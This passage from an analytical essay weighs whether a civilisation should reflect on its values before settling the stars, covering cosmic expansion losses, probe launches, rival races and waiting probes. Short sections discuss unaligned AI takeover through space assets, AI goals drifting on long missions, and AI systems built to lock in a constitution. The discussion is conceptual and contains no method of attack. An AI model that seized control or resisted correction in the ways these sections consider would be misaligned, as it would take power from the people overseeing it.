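0.5*f* + 0.8(1 − *f*) = 0.8 − 0.3*f*

If it reflects first, it puts everything it has to the best use but has lost a share *L* of the resources. The average value is

0.8(1 − *L*)

Expanding first is better if 0.3*f* is less than 0.8*L*, that is, if *f* is less than about 2.67*L*. The multiplier is above 1 because a resource put to a random use is still worth something on average, whereas a lost resource is worth nothing.

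Whether expanding first is better depends heavily on *L*. If waiting loses two millionths of the resources, *L* is 0.000002 and expanding first is better only if *f* is below about 0.000005. For a civilisation that settled a hundred thousand star systems, this means only about half of one system could become fixed too early, a standard hardly any real plan could meet. If waiting loses a fifth of the resources, *L* is 0.2 and *f* can be as high as about 0.53. Expanding first would yield 0.71 if three tenths of the resources became fixed, against 0.64 for reflecting first. If waiting loses more than three eighths, expanding first is better even if every use becomes fixed at once.

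*L* depends on how quickly resources disappear and on whether others take them, and *f* depends on who controls the resources after a civilisation acquires them. The model treats *L* and *f* as separate, but they may be connected, because rivals who increase the loss from waiting may also force a civilisation to commit its resources early to defend them.

### How much the values of the uses matter

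The choice of four uses makes little difference. With two uses the threshold is 4*L*, with ten it is 2.2*L*, and it never falls below 2*L* however many there are. How the values are distributed matters more. If *B* is the average value of a use fixed before reflection and *V* the average value of one chosen afterwards, expanding first is better when

*f* < *L* × *V*/(*V* − *B*)

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's model of five multiplied factors, for example, *B* would be about 0.03 and *V* about 0.59, which lowers the threshold to about 1.06*L*. The threshold can't fall below *L* unless *B* is negative, because otherwise a misused resource is worth at least as much as a lost one.

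However, some uses may be worse than leaving a planet empty, such as filling it with suffering. If the four uses have values between −1 and 1, a random use is worth nothing on average and the threshold is exactly *L*. If the values run from −3 to 1, a random use is worth −1 on average and the threshold is much stricter. Both calculations assume that a civilisation can leave its resources unused if it finds all four uses harmful.

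| Values of the possible uses | Average if fixed before reflection | Average if chosen after reflection | Expanding first is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four uses, each between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | *f* < 2.67*L* |
| Product of five factors | 0.03 | 0.59 | *f* < 1.06*L* |
| Four uses, each between −1 and 1 | 0 | 0.61 | *f* < *L* |
| Four uses, each between −3 and 1 | −1 | 0.39 | *f* < 0.28*L* |

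When *L* is 0.2, the fixed share can be over half in the first row but less than 6 per cent in the last. In the last row, a careful civilisation would never deliberately choose a random use, since it could leave the resources alone. But a use can become fixed without the whole civilisation choosing it, for example if independent settlers ignore instructions. People who, like Caleb, want above all to prevent vast suffering would give harmful uses even lower values, so they would accept almost no fixed share.

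### Rivals who would use the resources

The calculation so far counts resources lost by waiting as worth nothing. That is correct for a star that burns out, but another group might take a star and use it for something. If that group's use is worth *r* on average, reflecting first yields 0.8(1 − *L*) + *rL*, and expanding first is better when *f* is below (0.8 − *r*)*L*/0.3.

A rival that chose at random would produce an *r* of 0.5, which lowers the threshold from 2.67*L* to *L*. If the rival would reflect and then choose as well as the civilisation itself, *r* is 0.8 and losing resources to it loses no value, so expanding first can't be better. If the rival would use the resources harmfully, giving an *r* of −0.5, the threshold rises to 4.33*L*. The risk of losing resources to a rival is therefore a strong reason to hurry only if the rival would use them badly. Governments tend to assume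 this about their rivals, as in MacAskill's example of liberals and fascists, but some of them must be mistaken.

Hurrying may also cause a race like the one in Dai's model, in which each player lost a quarter of what it could have had. If expanding first caused waste on that scale and reflecting first avoided it, expanding first would be worse even with an *f* of zero, unless waiting lost more than a quarter of the resources. If the others will race whatever the civilisation does, its restraint would prevent only part of the waste, which weakens the case for reflecting first.

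### Diminishing returns

The model assumes that doubling resources doubles their value. Many people would disagree, and might think that a civilisation spread over a million galaxies is better than one in a single galaxy, but not a million times better. If value rises with the square root of resources, losing a fifth of them reduces value by only about 11 per cent.

Whether this favours waiting depends on how resources become fixed. In the original model, a 30 per cent chance that all resources become fixed is as bad on average as the certainty that 30 per cent of them do, but with diminishing returns the two differ. When *L* is 0.2, the highest acceptable chance of a single group gaining control of everything falls from 53 per cent to about 28 per cent, because a civilisation gains less from extra resources but would still lose just as much by using all of them badly.

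If only some of the resources become fixed, the rest may still be enough to achieve most of what is possible. Suppose fixed resources are useless but harmless. Expanding first leaves a share 1 − *f* for the best use, and reflecting first leaves 1 − *L*. The policy that leaves more is better, however quickly returns diminish. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to wait mainly when expansion might put everything under one permanent authority, or when the fixed resources would do harm.

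### Reflection that may fail

A civilisation might never reflect, might reach the wrong answer, or might ignore the right one. Suppose reflection succeeds with probability *p*, and otherwise the civilisation picks a use at random. If *p* is the same under both policies, expanding first is better when *f* is below *L*(1 + 5/(3*p*)). This threshold is 2.67*L* when *p* is 1 and 4.33*L* when *p* is 0.5. Unreliable reflection thus weakens the case for waiting, because the civilisation would be giving up resources for an answer it is less likely to find and use.

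The probability that reflection succeeds may differ between the policies, and this could matter more than *L* or *f*. Suppose reflection has a 90 per cent chance of success if it comes first. When *L* is 0.2, reflecting first yields about 0.62. Expanding first with an *f* of zero would do better if reflection then had more than a 39 per cent chance of success, so a civilisation could accept a large drop in the quality of its reflection in return for the extra resources.

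When *L* is 0.000002 and *f* is again zero, expanding first would be worse if it lowered the chance of success by more than about five in a million. A rise of the same size would make it better, even if about five millionths of the resources became fixed. Early settlements might make success more likely by protecting people from a catastrophe on Earth, or less likely by creating powerful owners who don't want anyone to reconsider. If waiting loses so little, even a tiny effect on the chance of success would outweigh all the resources a civilisation could save by hurrying.

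## How much waiting would cost

A civilisation that waits can lose resources to the expansion of the universe, which carries galaxies out of reach, and to rivals, who may take whatever it leaves alone. The loss to expansion is tiny for every length of reflection anyone has proposed. The loss to rivals could be nothing or nearly everything, depending on who they are and whether they would agree to wait too.

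### Why galaxies slip out of reach

Distant galaxies are moving away from ours because the space in between is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Light sent towards a galaxy has to cross the space already in between and the new space that appears along the way. If the galaxy is far enough away, the gap grows faster than the light can close it, and no ship could travel faster. Gravity holds our galaxy and its 54 companions in the Local Group together, so these will stay within reach.

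In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates the size of the affectable region, which is everything that something leaving Earth today at up to the speed of light could ever reach. It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. Its radius shrinks by about one light year each year. Because a sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, the share lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies.

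| Delay | Share of the affectable region lost |
|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 50 million years | 1% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

Reflecting for 10,000 years would therefore lose two millionths of the galaxies, or about 30,000, and reflecting for MacAskill's million years would lose one in 5,000. In the break-even model, losses this small justify expanding first only if almost nothing becomes fixed too early.

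Stars also keep burning while nobody uses their light. The Sun has about five billion years left, so waiting a million years would waste about 0.02 per cent of its remaining sunlight.

These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. If it faded enough for the acceleration to stop, the number of reachable galaxies would have no limit and there would be less reason to hurry. If it grew denser, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and a civilisation would have less time for everything. Ord treats constant density as the best-supported model but not as settled.

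### Bostrom's argument about delay

Even a tiny proportion of the universe is an enormous amount of resources. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many possible lives we lose by delaying our use of the Virgo Supercluster. This collection of galaxies, which includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom estimated that one star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second and that simulating a human brain takes at most about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at once, so each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ possible lives. Even if only biological people count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is over ten trillion lives per second.

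Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed in settling space. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could change the date of settlement by only years or decades, while a catastrophe could mean losing everything. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. If the resources last for at least a billion years, a delay of ten million would lose at most 1 per cent of them. Under Ord's figures, the delay could be even longer, because the expansion of the universe takes about 50 million years to put 1 per cent of the resources out of reach.

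The same comparison can count against waiting. Suppose settling other stars would remove a one-in-a-million yearly risk of extinction. Waiting 10,000 years would then add a 1 per cent risk of extinction, which is 5,000 times the loss to cosmic expansion. Nearly all the loss from waiting would therefore come from keeping everyone around one star. Ord and MacAskill want humanity to achieve existential security before it reflects, which would remove most of this loss if people could achieve it without leaving the solar system.

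Bostrom's conclusion also depends on caring about people who may never exist. Someone who cares only about people alive today has more reason to hurry, because those people can benefit from settling the stars only if they live to see it. Bostrom thought it unwise to put the chance of that below 1 per cent, given how unreliable technology forecasts have been. But medicine that kept people alive until an early settlement might also keep them alive through a period of reflection, as long as the reflection did not delay the medicine.

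### Six hours of sunlight

A civilisation that waited could still leave quickly once it decided to. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe how humanity could send probes to every galaxy within reach. Robots would first take Mercury apart. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface and use a tenth of the energy to throw material into space, where factories would turn it into mirrors. The mirrors would send back more energy, which would speed up the mining. Even if the material took five years to process, a swarm of mirrors would surround the Sun after about 31 years. The robots would dismantle most of the planet in the last four years.

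The swarm would then power a launcher, such as a long row of magnetic coils. Each probe would carry a rocket for slowing down and a replicator, a machine weighing about 30 grams that could copy itself and build factories from local rock. Armstrong and Sandberg compare three kinds of rocket:

| Rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass at launch | Probes per galaxy | Galaxies reached | Sun's output needed |
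|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 2 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 2 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 40 | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The figures in the last column allow for energy wasted in the mirrors and the launcher. They depend heavily on the 30-gram replicator, which nobody knows how to build. With a 500-tonne replicator, which Armstrong and Sandberg consider a reasonable upper limit, the fusion version would need 11,400 years of the Sun's output. That is longer than some of the proposed reflections, but very short compared with the age of a galaxy.

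Dust is another weak point. At 99 per cent of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe. About 31 probes would have to leave for one to reach the most distant galaxies. That number rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to over 700 trillion.

### Slow ships and late ships

The speed of the ships matters far more than the date they leave. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a civilisation that launches at 80 per cent of light speed instead of 99 per cent reaches 82 per cent fewer galaxies. A civilisation with the faster ships would have to wait about ten billion years to lose as many. If a civilisation with the slower ships spent a million years learning to build the faster ones, it would reach over five times as many galaxies and lose only 0.02 per cent of them to the delay.

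Ord's method gives slow ships a smaller penalty. For each method, the table shows the volume a ship could reach as a share of the volume light could reach.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Ship keeps its speed (Ord) | Ship coasts (Armstrong and Sandberg) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 51% | 12% |
| 99% | 97% | 64% |

The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies around it. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes get one initial push and then coast. Ord's ships keep up their speed, either with continuous thrust or by stopping at galaxies on the way and accelerating again. A ship that always travels at half the speed of light gets half as far as light, and so reaches an eighth of the volume. The totals also differ, partly because Ord uses a higher estimate of galaxy density.

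Ships that stop on the way would probably need to mine and build at each stop. To reach the larger shares in the table, a civilisation might therefore have to use some galaxies as fuel depots before it had decided what it wanted to do with them.

Sending slow ships early is not necessarily a mistake, because faster ones can follow. A ship at 99 per cent of light speed that leaves 10,000 years after a ship at 80 per cent will overtake it about 42,000 light years from home, less than halfway across the Milky Way. A rival with slower ships and a 10,000-year head start could therefore take many nearby stars, but the faster ships would reach other galaxies first.

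However, if the ships are equally fast, whoever leaves first arrives first everywhere, so a lead of one year is as good as a lead of a thousand. A one-year delay could therefore let a rival take all the galaxies, although cosmic expansion would put only one part in 5 billion of them out of reach in that time.

### A race for the Sun

The first such race would probably be for the solar system. *How to make the future better* warns that one country or company could gain more power there than all the others. Ord's figures put the Sun's energy output at about 30 trillion times humanity's energy use.

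Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* says that a country that dominated the solar system would dominate economically, but leaves open whether the leading country would take nearly all of the solar system's resources. If a country with 60 per cent of the world's output could seize over 90 per cent of those resources, going into space could turn a lead into dominance. Otherwise, going into space could only help an already dominant country make its position permanent.

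Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury shows how quickly a small lead might grow. Getting from one square kilometre of panels to a complete swarm takes about 55 doublings, with one every seven months on average. A rival that started the same process a year later would have about a third as much power as the leader while both were growing, and one that started five years later would have less than a hundredth. Growth must stop once all the sunlight is being collected, but by then the leader might be collecting nearly all of it.

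A leader might also try to stop its rivals from reaching space. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers a country that fills the space around Earth with debris, or threatens to, so that nobody else can launch. If a rocket hits seven pieces of debris on average and any collision destroys it, about one rocket in 1,100 gets through, so a rival might need close to a thousand launches to get one into space. With an average of fifteen pieces, it might need over two million. *Could space debris block access to outer space?* nevertheless concludes that deliberate debris is a much smaller strategic concern than it first seemed, and that other ways of blocking launches might work much better.

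### Unaligned AI

Losing the stars to an unaligned AI could be worse than losing them to another country, because the AI might use them for things of no value to anyone. But the AI would probably have to defeat humanity on Earth first. *AI takeover using space assets* concludes that a superintelligent AI probably could not gain lasting control of the world through space systems alone, though they could help it cause considerably more disruption.

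If so, the danger comes mainly from failing to align AI, and it adds to the loss from waiting only if expanding earlier would have prevented it. Probes launched before an AI took over could stay ahead of any ships it sent that were no faster. However, a probe that can settle a galaxy by itself needs very capable AI, so hurrying to launch such probes might cause the takeover that people were trying to escape.

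### Other civilisations

Humanity cannot make an agreement with aliens it has never met. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had left two billion years ago. If they had left five billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light, they could have come from 388 million. Nobody has seen any sign of such probes, which suggests that expanding civilisations are rare. These civilisations may also be hiding, since Armstrong and Sandberg think that taking over the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.

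The economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors later proposed a less reassuring explanation, based on what they call grabby aliens. These civilisations expand fast, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Humanity could only have arisen somewhere they had not yet reached, so their absence here is weak evidence that they are absent elsewhere. The model also explains why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history, since grabby civilisations would leave no room for later ones to arise. Hanson and his co-authors estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that our descendants might meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

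Even then, a civilisation would lose little by waiting. Suppose two civilisations expand towards each other at the same speed and will meet in a billion years. If one of them waits a year, the border between them moves towards it by half the distance its ships travel in a year. If rivals surround it on every side, it would lose about 0.15 per cent of its territory by waiting a million years, and about 0.0015 per cent by waiting 10,000 years. These losses are seven or eight times as large as the losses from cosmic expansion.

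A civilisation that stayed at home might also see the others coming. As Ord explains, light from an expanding civilisation arrives before its ships, though not by much if the ships are fast. If the civilisation started a billion light years away, the warning would be 250 million years for ships travelling at 80 per cent of light speed and about ten million years at 99 per cent. Aliens who avoided visible activity until they arrived would give no warning.

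### Burning the commons

Rivals could also destroy resources while competing for them. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) analyses colonists who spread from star to star when nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so each star belongs to whoever lands first.

Suppose the colonists at each star can launch a million ships and one in ten survives the journey, so each colony produces 100,000 new ones. Some colonists could fly faster, lose many more ships to collisions, and still multiply. They would reach the empty stars first, and their descendants would dominate the frontier until colonists who flew even faster overtook them. The frontier stops speeding up only when about one ship in a million survives and each colony produces, on average, one successor. By then the colonists at the frontier are using everything they can spare to reach the next star first.

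Hanson expects few colonists to stay far behind the frontier, where large amounts of resources might go unused. He also finds two cases in which even colonists shaped by this competition should stay home until their economy's growth slows, because they can then launch more ships. So even a civilisation that cares only about winning the race might have reason to wait.

Armstrong and Sandberg object that this kind of selection needs many generations of colonies. If probes fly directly to distant galaxies, two or three generations can settle everything, which leaves little time for the most reckless colonists to take over. The original civilisation could also keep more control.

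Judging by their figures, a race for speed would not use much energy either. With their antimatter rocket, a probe travelling at 99.9 per cent of light speed takes about 27 times as much energy as one travelling at 99 per cent, because it needs more fuel to stop as well as a harder push at the start. Over a billion light years, the faster probe arrives about nine million years earlier, so a rival would be tempted. But the whole launch would take only about three days of the Sun's output, plus whatever was needed to replace probes lost to dust. A race that wasted a quarter of the resources, as in Dai's model, would probably have to involve fighting or much heavier losses on the way.

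### Whether an agreement could remove the loss

In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. An agreement among humans could, in principle, remove the largest loss from waiting, which is the loss to human rivals. It would not stop aliens or slow the expansion of the universe, but waiting loses little to either. Existing space law does not prevent the loss to rivals, so countries would need a new agreement, and they would keep it only if they expected to catch anyone who broke it.

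A launch to every reachable galaxy would be hard to hide. A magnetic launcher that brought probes to 80 per cent of light speed at 1,000 times the acceleration of Earth's gravity would have to be about 40 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Lasers could do without the long track but would need enormous power. The early stages would be less obvious, because a square kilometre of solar panels and a small mine on Mercury might look like an ordinary business. Most of Mercury would be mined in the last four years, so governments that waited for unmistakable evidence would have little time to respond.

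A few probes would be much easier to hide than billions. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter probes needs about 6 × 10¹⁸ joules, roughly what humanity uses in six days. A small group with its own industry in space might be able to supply that long before anyone had surrounded the Sun. If the probe settled another star system, it could build a launcher there, and people on Earth would find out years later. An agreement that stopped 99 launches out of 100 might therefore achieve very little.

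For now, governments can watch everyone capable of starting to expand into space. According to the investment firm a16z, only 14 organisations successfully launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025. Six were Chinese, four were American, and four were from other countries. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could cover ten of the 14, though these two governments have the most reason to distrust each other. An agreement would be easiest to enforce if countries made it before an industry in space can build its own ships, because control over launch sites on Earth will matter much less after that.

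The temptation to cheat depends on how large a share each party expects from keeping the agreement. Suppose *n* parties have agreed to divide the stars equally after reflecting, and a party that cheats gets everything if it succeeds and nothing if the others catch it. A party then gains more on average by cheating if its chance of success is above 1/*n*. Two great powers would both keep the agreement if each expected cheating to fail more than half the time. With a hundred parties, inspectors would have to catch 99 per cent of attempts to deter cheating.

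Parties that care less about gaining additional galaxies are easier to deter. If value rises with the square root of resources, half the galaxies are worth 71 per cent as much as all of them, so one of two equal powers would cheat only if its chance of success were above 71 per cent. For one of a hundred equal parties, the threshold is 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if value is proportional to resources.

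Fear could lead parties to cheat even if none of them wants more resources. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine alien civilisations that would each be happy to leave the universe empty, but won't risk another civilisation using its resources against them. Each knows that the others think the same way and will see its defensive moves as attacks, so each tries to take everything first. Countries are better placed than these aliens because they can talk to one another and inspect one another's equipment.

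The longer the reflection lasts, the more likely it is that an agreement will break down before it ends. Suppose the chance of a breakdown is 1 per cent a year and the side that kept its word would then lose half its resources to a rival. That side's expected loss is about 5 per cent of its resources over ten years and 32 per cent over a century. If the rival's use of the resources is worth nothing, then under the break-even model expanding first is better than reflecting for ten years if less than about 13 per cent of the resources become fixed. For a century of reflection, the limit is about 85 per cent. The expansion of the universe would put only two billionths of the galaxies out of reach in ten years, so any need to keep the reflection short would come from politics.

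The parties could also remove the advantage of leaving first by sending probes together. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation worried about rivals might station "police probes" across the universe, which would use almost no resources and prevent anyone from making unauthorised changes. If countries launched such probes jointly, the probes could keep the galaxies unused while people reflected. Most of the probes would be too far away to recall, so the plan would work only if they could be relied on to hand over the galaxies once people had decided what to do with them.

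## Whether settled resources could still serve values chosen later

A civilisation that expands first can benefit from later reflection only if it can still redirect what it has acquired. This would be easiest if nobody lived in the places it had expanded into. MacAskill describes the most favourable design, in which a probe's robots build up an industry around a distant star, then wait for people at home to decide how to use its resources and send instructions.

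Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, traces the idea of probes that wait to Ronald Bracewell, who thought an advanced civilisation might station probes in other star systems, where they would remain until they detected technology on a nearby planet. Hein and Baxter have since described a probe that could found a human colony by printing DNA at its destination, from data it carried or received from Earth. If Earth sent the data later, people could launch the probe before deciding who the colonists would be.

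### What a waiting probe has to do

For the plan to work, the probe must arrive in working order, limit what it builds, keep its original purpose while it waits, recognise a genuine message, and obey it. A probe that breaks down on the way leaves its star as it was. A failure at any later step may settle how the star is used before anyone has worked out how it should be used, and so add to the fixed share, *f*.

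In the break-even model, with no rivals and a million-year reflection, expanding first is better only if *f* is below about 0.0005, so each of the four later steps could fail in no more than about one system in 7,500. If waiting would let rivals take and waste a fifth of the resources, *f* could be as high as 0.53, and each step would need to succeed only about 83 per cent of the time.

Limiting construction is difficult because the robots have to copy themselves. If a probe starts with one 30-gram replicator, the size Armstrong and Sandberg assume, 40 doublings produce about a trillion machines weighing 33 million tonnes in total. All of them must then stop copying themselves. Another 43 doublings would use up a planet the size of Mercury, so a single machine that kept copying itself could consume the planet unless the others destroyed it and its descendants.

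Keeping the instructions intact may be easier. Suppose a probe stores nine copies of them and compares the copies once a century, correcting any bit that disagrees with the majority. If each copy of a bit has a one in a million chance of going wrong per century, and the faults are independent, the probe could store a million billion bits for ten billion years with about a one in 80,000 chance of losing any of them. With a single copy, errors would be practically certain.

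But some faults would not be independent. A design flaw could affect all nine copies at once, and an AI might come to interpret perfectly preserved instructions differently. A probe that only listens for a signal could be very simple, but one that has to hold a star against rivals may need to learn and invent, and what it learns could change how it behaves. *AGI and Lock-in*, as MacAskill explains it, proposes storing the original AI and reloading it from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goals. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

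Human settlers would be harder to keep to the plan. Ord warns that a civilisation's values might drift so far during a long expansion that something very different replaced it, and we might then say that the original had not survived. He leaves open whether the change would usually be for the better.

### Recognising and obeying the message

Anyone with a powerful transmitter could send orders to a distant probe, so the probe needs a way to identify the right sender. The people at home could sign each message digitally with a secret key, and the probe would check the signature with a matching public key it had carried from the start. Whoever had the secret key would control every star the probes had occupied.

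To reduce this danger, people could divide the key among ten governments and require seven of them to sign, but any four could then keep the stars idle forever by refusing. The signature would also have to withstand every advance in code-breaking during the reflection. A probe that left before the reflection would still use its original method of checking signatures, while a forger might have a million more years of mathematics to draw on.

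If someone stole the key and sent a false order, it would be hard to correct because nothing can overtake a radio message. A correction sent a year later would reach every probe a year after the order did. Engineers could therefore make each probe wait a thousand years before acting on an order, and cancel the order if a contrary one arrived in the meantime. The wait would be short compared with the journey, but a thief could use the same rule to block genuine orders.

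The probe must then obey. A long reflection might reach conclusions that would have seemed absurd or repugnant when the probe left, and keeping the choice open would have been most worthwhile in those cases. A probe designed to refuse repugnant orders might reject the correct answer as a fraud, while one designed to accept anything with a valid signature would also carry out a monstrous order from someone who had stolen the key.

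### How far a late message can travel

When people finish reflecting, they can send a message only to places that are still in the affectable region. Ord shows that ships that keep up a constant share *F* of light speed can get *F* times as far as light. Let *R* be the radius of the affectable region today, 16.5 billion light years, and *r* its smaller radius when the reflection ends. Then:

- Probes that leave today can reach a distance of *FR*.
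- A message sent after the reflection can reach a distance of *r*.
- Probes that leave after the reflection can reach a distance of *Fr*.

Ord calculates these limits for ships and signals in general. The table applies them to waiting probes, assuming they travel at 99 per cent of light speed, which is an inference from his results. All figures are shares of the galaxies affectable today.

| Length of reflection | Early probes reach | Late message reaches | Late probes reach | Early probes beyond the message |
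|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 97.03% | 99.98% | 97.01% | None |
| 1 billion years | 97% | 80% | 78% | 17% |
| 10 billion years | 97% | 20% | 19% | 77% |

A civilisation could therefore act on its conclusions in nearly the same galaxies whether it sent probes early and a message later, or waited to send probes. After a million years of reflection, sending probes early would add 0.02 per cent of the galaxies. After a billion years, it would add about 2 per cent. Another 17 per cent would be settled but out of the message's reach, so whatever had settled them would have to decide for itself.

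Launching probes early adds more if ships are slow, because the later message travels at the speed of light. Early probes travelling at 80 per cent of light speed could reach 51 per cent of the galaxies, and a message sent after a billion years could still reach all of these. Probes of the same speed launched after the billion years could reach only 41 per cent. But a civilisation that used some of that time to develop ships capable of 99 per cent of light speed could reach 78 per cent.

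After a reflection of a million years, hardly any of the early probes would have arrived. The fastest would have travelled just under a million light years, and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away. A message sent at the end of the reflection would catch up with a probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed about 100 million years after the probe's launch, 99 million light years from home. Only about one five-millionth of the affectable region's volume is closer than that. Nearly all the probes could therefore receive the result of the reflection before they had occupied anything.

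Some probes might be unable to receive signals while moving, and the message would reach their destinations before they did. If the destination was a billion light years away, the message would arrive about nine million years before the probe, so people at home would have to keep repeating it for at least that long. Signals also weaken and stretch to longer wavelengths as they travel. Ord notes that some of the light and radio waves we send out today will approach the edge of the affectable region but may be impossible to detect there. The practical range of a message could therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

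People can send instructions to more distant galaxies than they can hear back from. A probe's report can reach home only if the probe travels no more than half the radius of the affectable region, and Ord estimates that only about two billion galaxies are that close. If the probe also needs a reply, the outward trip, the report and the reply must together fit within the radius, which limits the distance to about a third of the radius and the number of galaxies to about 700 million. For most of the 20 billion affectable galaxies, people would have to write instructions without ever learning what the probe had found.

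Ord expects that nearby groups of galaxies could exchange hundreds of messages before the expansion of the universe isolates them in about 150 billion years. He says a civilisation would need to set its outposts on a good course before then. Isolation would at least prevent a disaster in one place from spreading to the others, and it might allow each outpost more freedom.

If reflection takes a million years or less, the main benefit of sending probes early would be occupying places before rivals did. Sandberg (2018) points out in *Space races* that a group with a big enough lead can permanently outrun its rivals by settling places they can no longer reach. But the probes would preserve the choice of how to use those places only if they could hold the places and would later hand them over.

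### Holding a star against rivals

Sandberg assumes that nobody can take resources that another group has claimed, partly because a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could use a scorched-earth defence. It could threaten to destroy a star system's resources if anyone invaded, so an invader would use up resources on the voyage and gain nothing. The threat would deter only invaders who came for the resources, not those who wanted to end suffering in the system or remove a military danger.

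An undecided civilisation would have more trouble making this threat credible. It would think the invader might use the star fairly well, and so might prefer surrender to destruction, like player A in Dai's button game. It could build probes that carried out the threat automatically, but that would mean deciding before the reflection that under certain conditions the star should be of no use to anyone.

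If defence dominance did hold, the first allocation of star systems could become permanent. In the break-even model, *f* would then be at least the share of resources held by owners who would ignore the results of the reflection. If those owners held 30 per cent of the stars, *f* would be at least 0.3, even if everyone else left their stars untouched.

### Three ways to allocate the stars

MacAskill considers three ways to make the first allocation. One is finders keepers, under which the groups with the most power when settlement began could keep it indefinitely. The result might be very unequal. In Sandberg's model of a race, if two groups can see each other's plans, the richer one can send a faster probe to every star its rival is aiming for. A group with 60 per cent of the resources could therefore win every star that both groups wanted.

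The poorer group might do better by sending fewer but faster probes, or by launching in secret. Once both groups' probes were travelling at the highest practical speed, the richer group would no longer be faster, and each race would become a gamble. Sandberg finds that groups may prefer to wait until their technology is fully developed, but waiting favours the richer group, so the poorer one has a reason to launch early and in secret. Under a finders-keepers rule, the groups likely to lose a fair race would therefore have the strongest reason to hurry.

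An auction might give a group with 60 per cent of the money about 60 per cent of the stars. This would be less unequal than if the other groups lost every race for them, but it could make one day's distribution of wealth permanent. The auctioneers would also need the power to keep out anyone who hadn't paid. They could share the proceeds equally, but if stars were the only thing worth owning in the long run, people who received money instead of stars would still have lost most of their influence.

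The third possibility is to allocate the stars according to some principle, such as an equal share for everyone alive. MacAskill warns that the principle might be misguided, and that those who chose it might not care how it would distribute power in the long run. They would also have to decide whether people born later should receive anything and whether digital minds should count, which are questions that people might expect the reflection to answer.

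Governments could use any of these methods to grant temporary rights instead of permanent ones. But if stars are much easier to hold than to take, a tenant who refuses to leave is as secure as an owner. Governments would then need some other way to remove the tenant, such as building the probe to give up the star when its term ends.

### The case against assuming defence dominance

Past defensive advantages have been temporary. MacAskill points out that castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. He thinks advanced technology might create a lasting defensive advantage, and he considers this plausible for star systems.

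JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that attackers will have the advantage in the long run. Today's countries took thousands of years to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. Future weapons might include self-copying machines that seek out and destroy life throughout a galaxy. They might also include vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path. JordanStone gives a 50 per cent chance that vacuum decay is physically possible and thinks no defence could stop it.

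The danger increases with the number of places where someone could cause such a disaster. If the chance of one starting in each settled star system were one in a trillion per year, a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would face a risk of nearly 10 per cent per year. JordanStone infers that a disaster would almost certainly happen eventually unless a very effective form of government prevented it.

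A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* replies that a civilisation could defend itself against many of these threats, including hostile self-copying probes, and that others depend on doubtful assumptions about physics. JordanStone also says that star systems might be easier to defend than to attack in the short term. Even a temporary advantage would be enough to cause trouble, because the first owners could use the time to become so well established that later weapons could destroy them but not make them leave.

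Being able to destroy a star system doesn't mean being able to take it over intact. If people concluded after a long reflection that someone was misusing a star, vacuum decay would not help them put it to better use. They might be able to threaten the owners with weapons of this kind, but the owners could make similar threats. JordanStone's argument therefore gives reason to doubt that the owners would be safe, but little reason to expect that anyone could redirect their resources.

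If attackers could easily capture star systems intact, the first allocation would not be permanent, but waiting probes also could not hold the systems for their senders. The plan requires that almost nobody can take a system, but that the probes' senders can reclaim it with a signed message. A reliable key might make this possible for uncrewed probes. Independent settlers could not be controlled this way, and the advantage of defence over attack would protect them from the people who had sent them.

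People may still be able to correct a mistake for some time after a launch. JordanStone notes that the first interstellar missions will probably be slow, so later ships could catch up with them. At 5 per cent of light speed, a craft would take about 85 years to reach the nearest star. A ship at 50 per cent would take less than nine, so it could leave 76 years after the first craft and still arrive before it. This might be enough time to bring the first settlers under a later agreement, if they were willing. They would be much harder to catch if they had a fast ship of their own or set out for another star soon after arriving.

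### AI systems that enforce a goal forever

The methods that would keep a probe faithful to the instruction to wait could also keep it faithful to anything else. MacAskill summarises the method of *AGI and Lock-in* in four steps, using the example of a dominant world power that wants to preserve a constitution:

- Its engineers build an AI system that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
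- The government gives the system the means to enforce it. The AI might run the country itself, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution and prevent people from building robots that don't.
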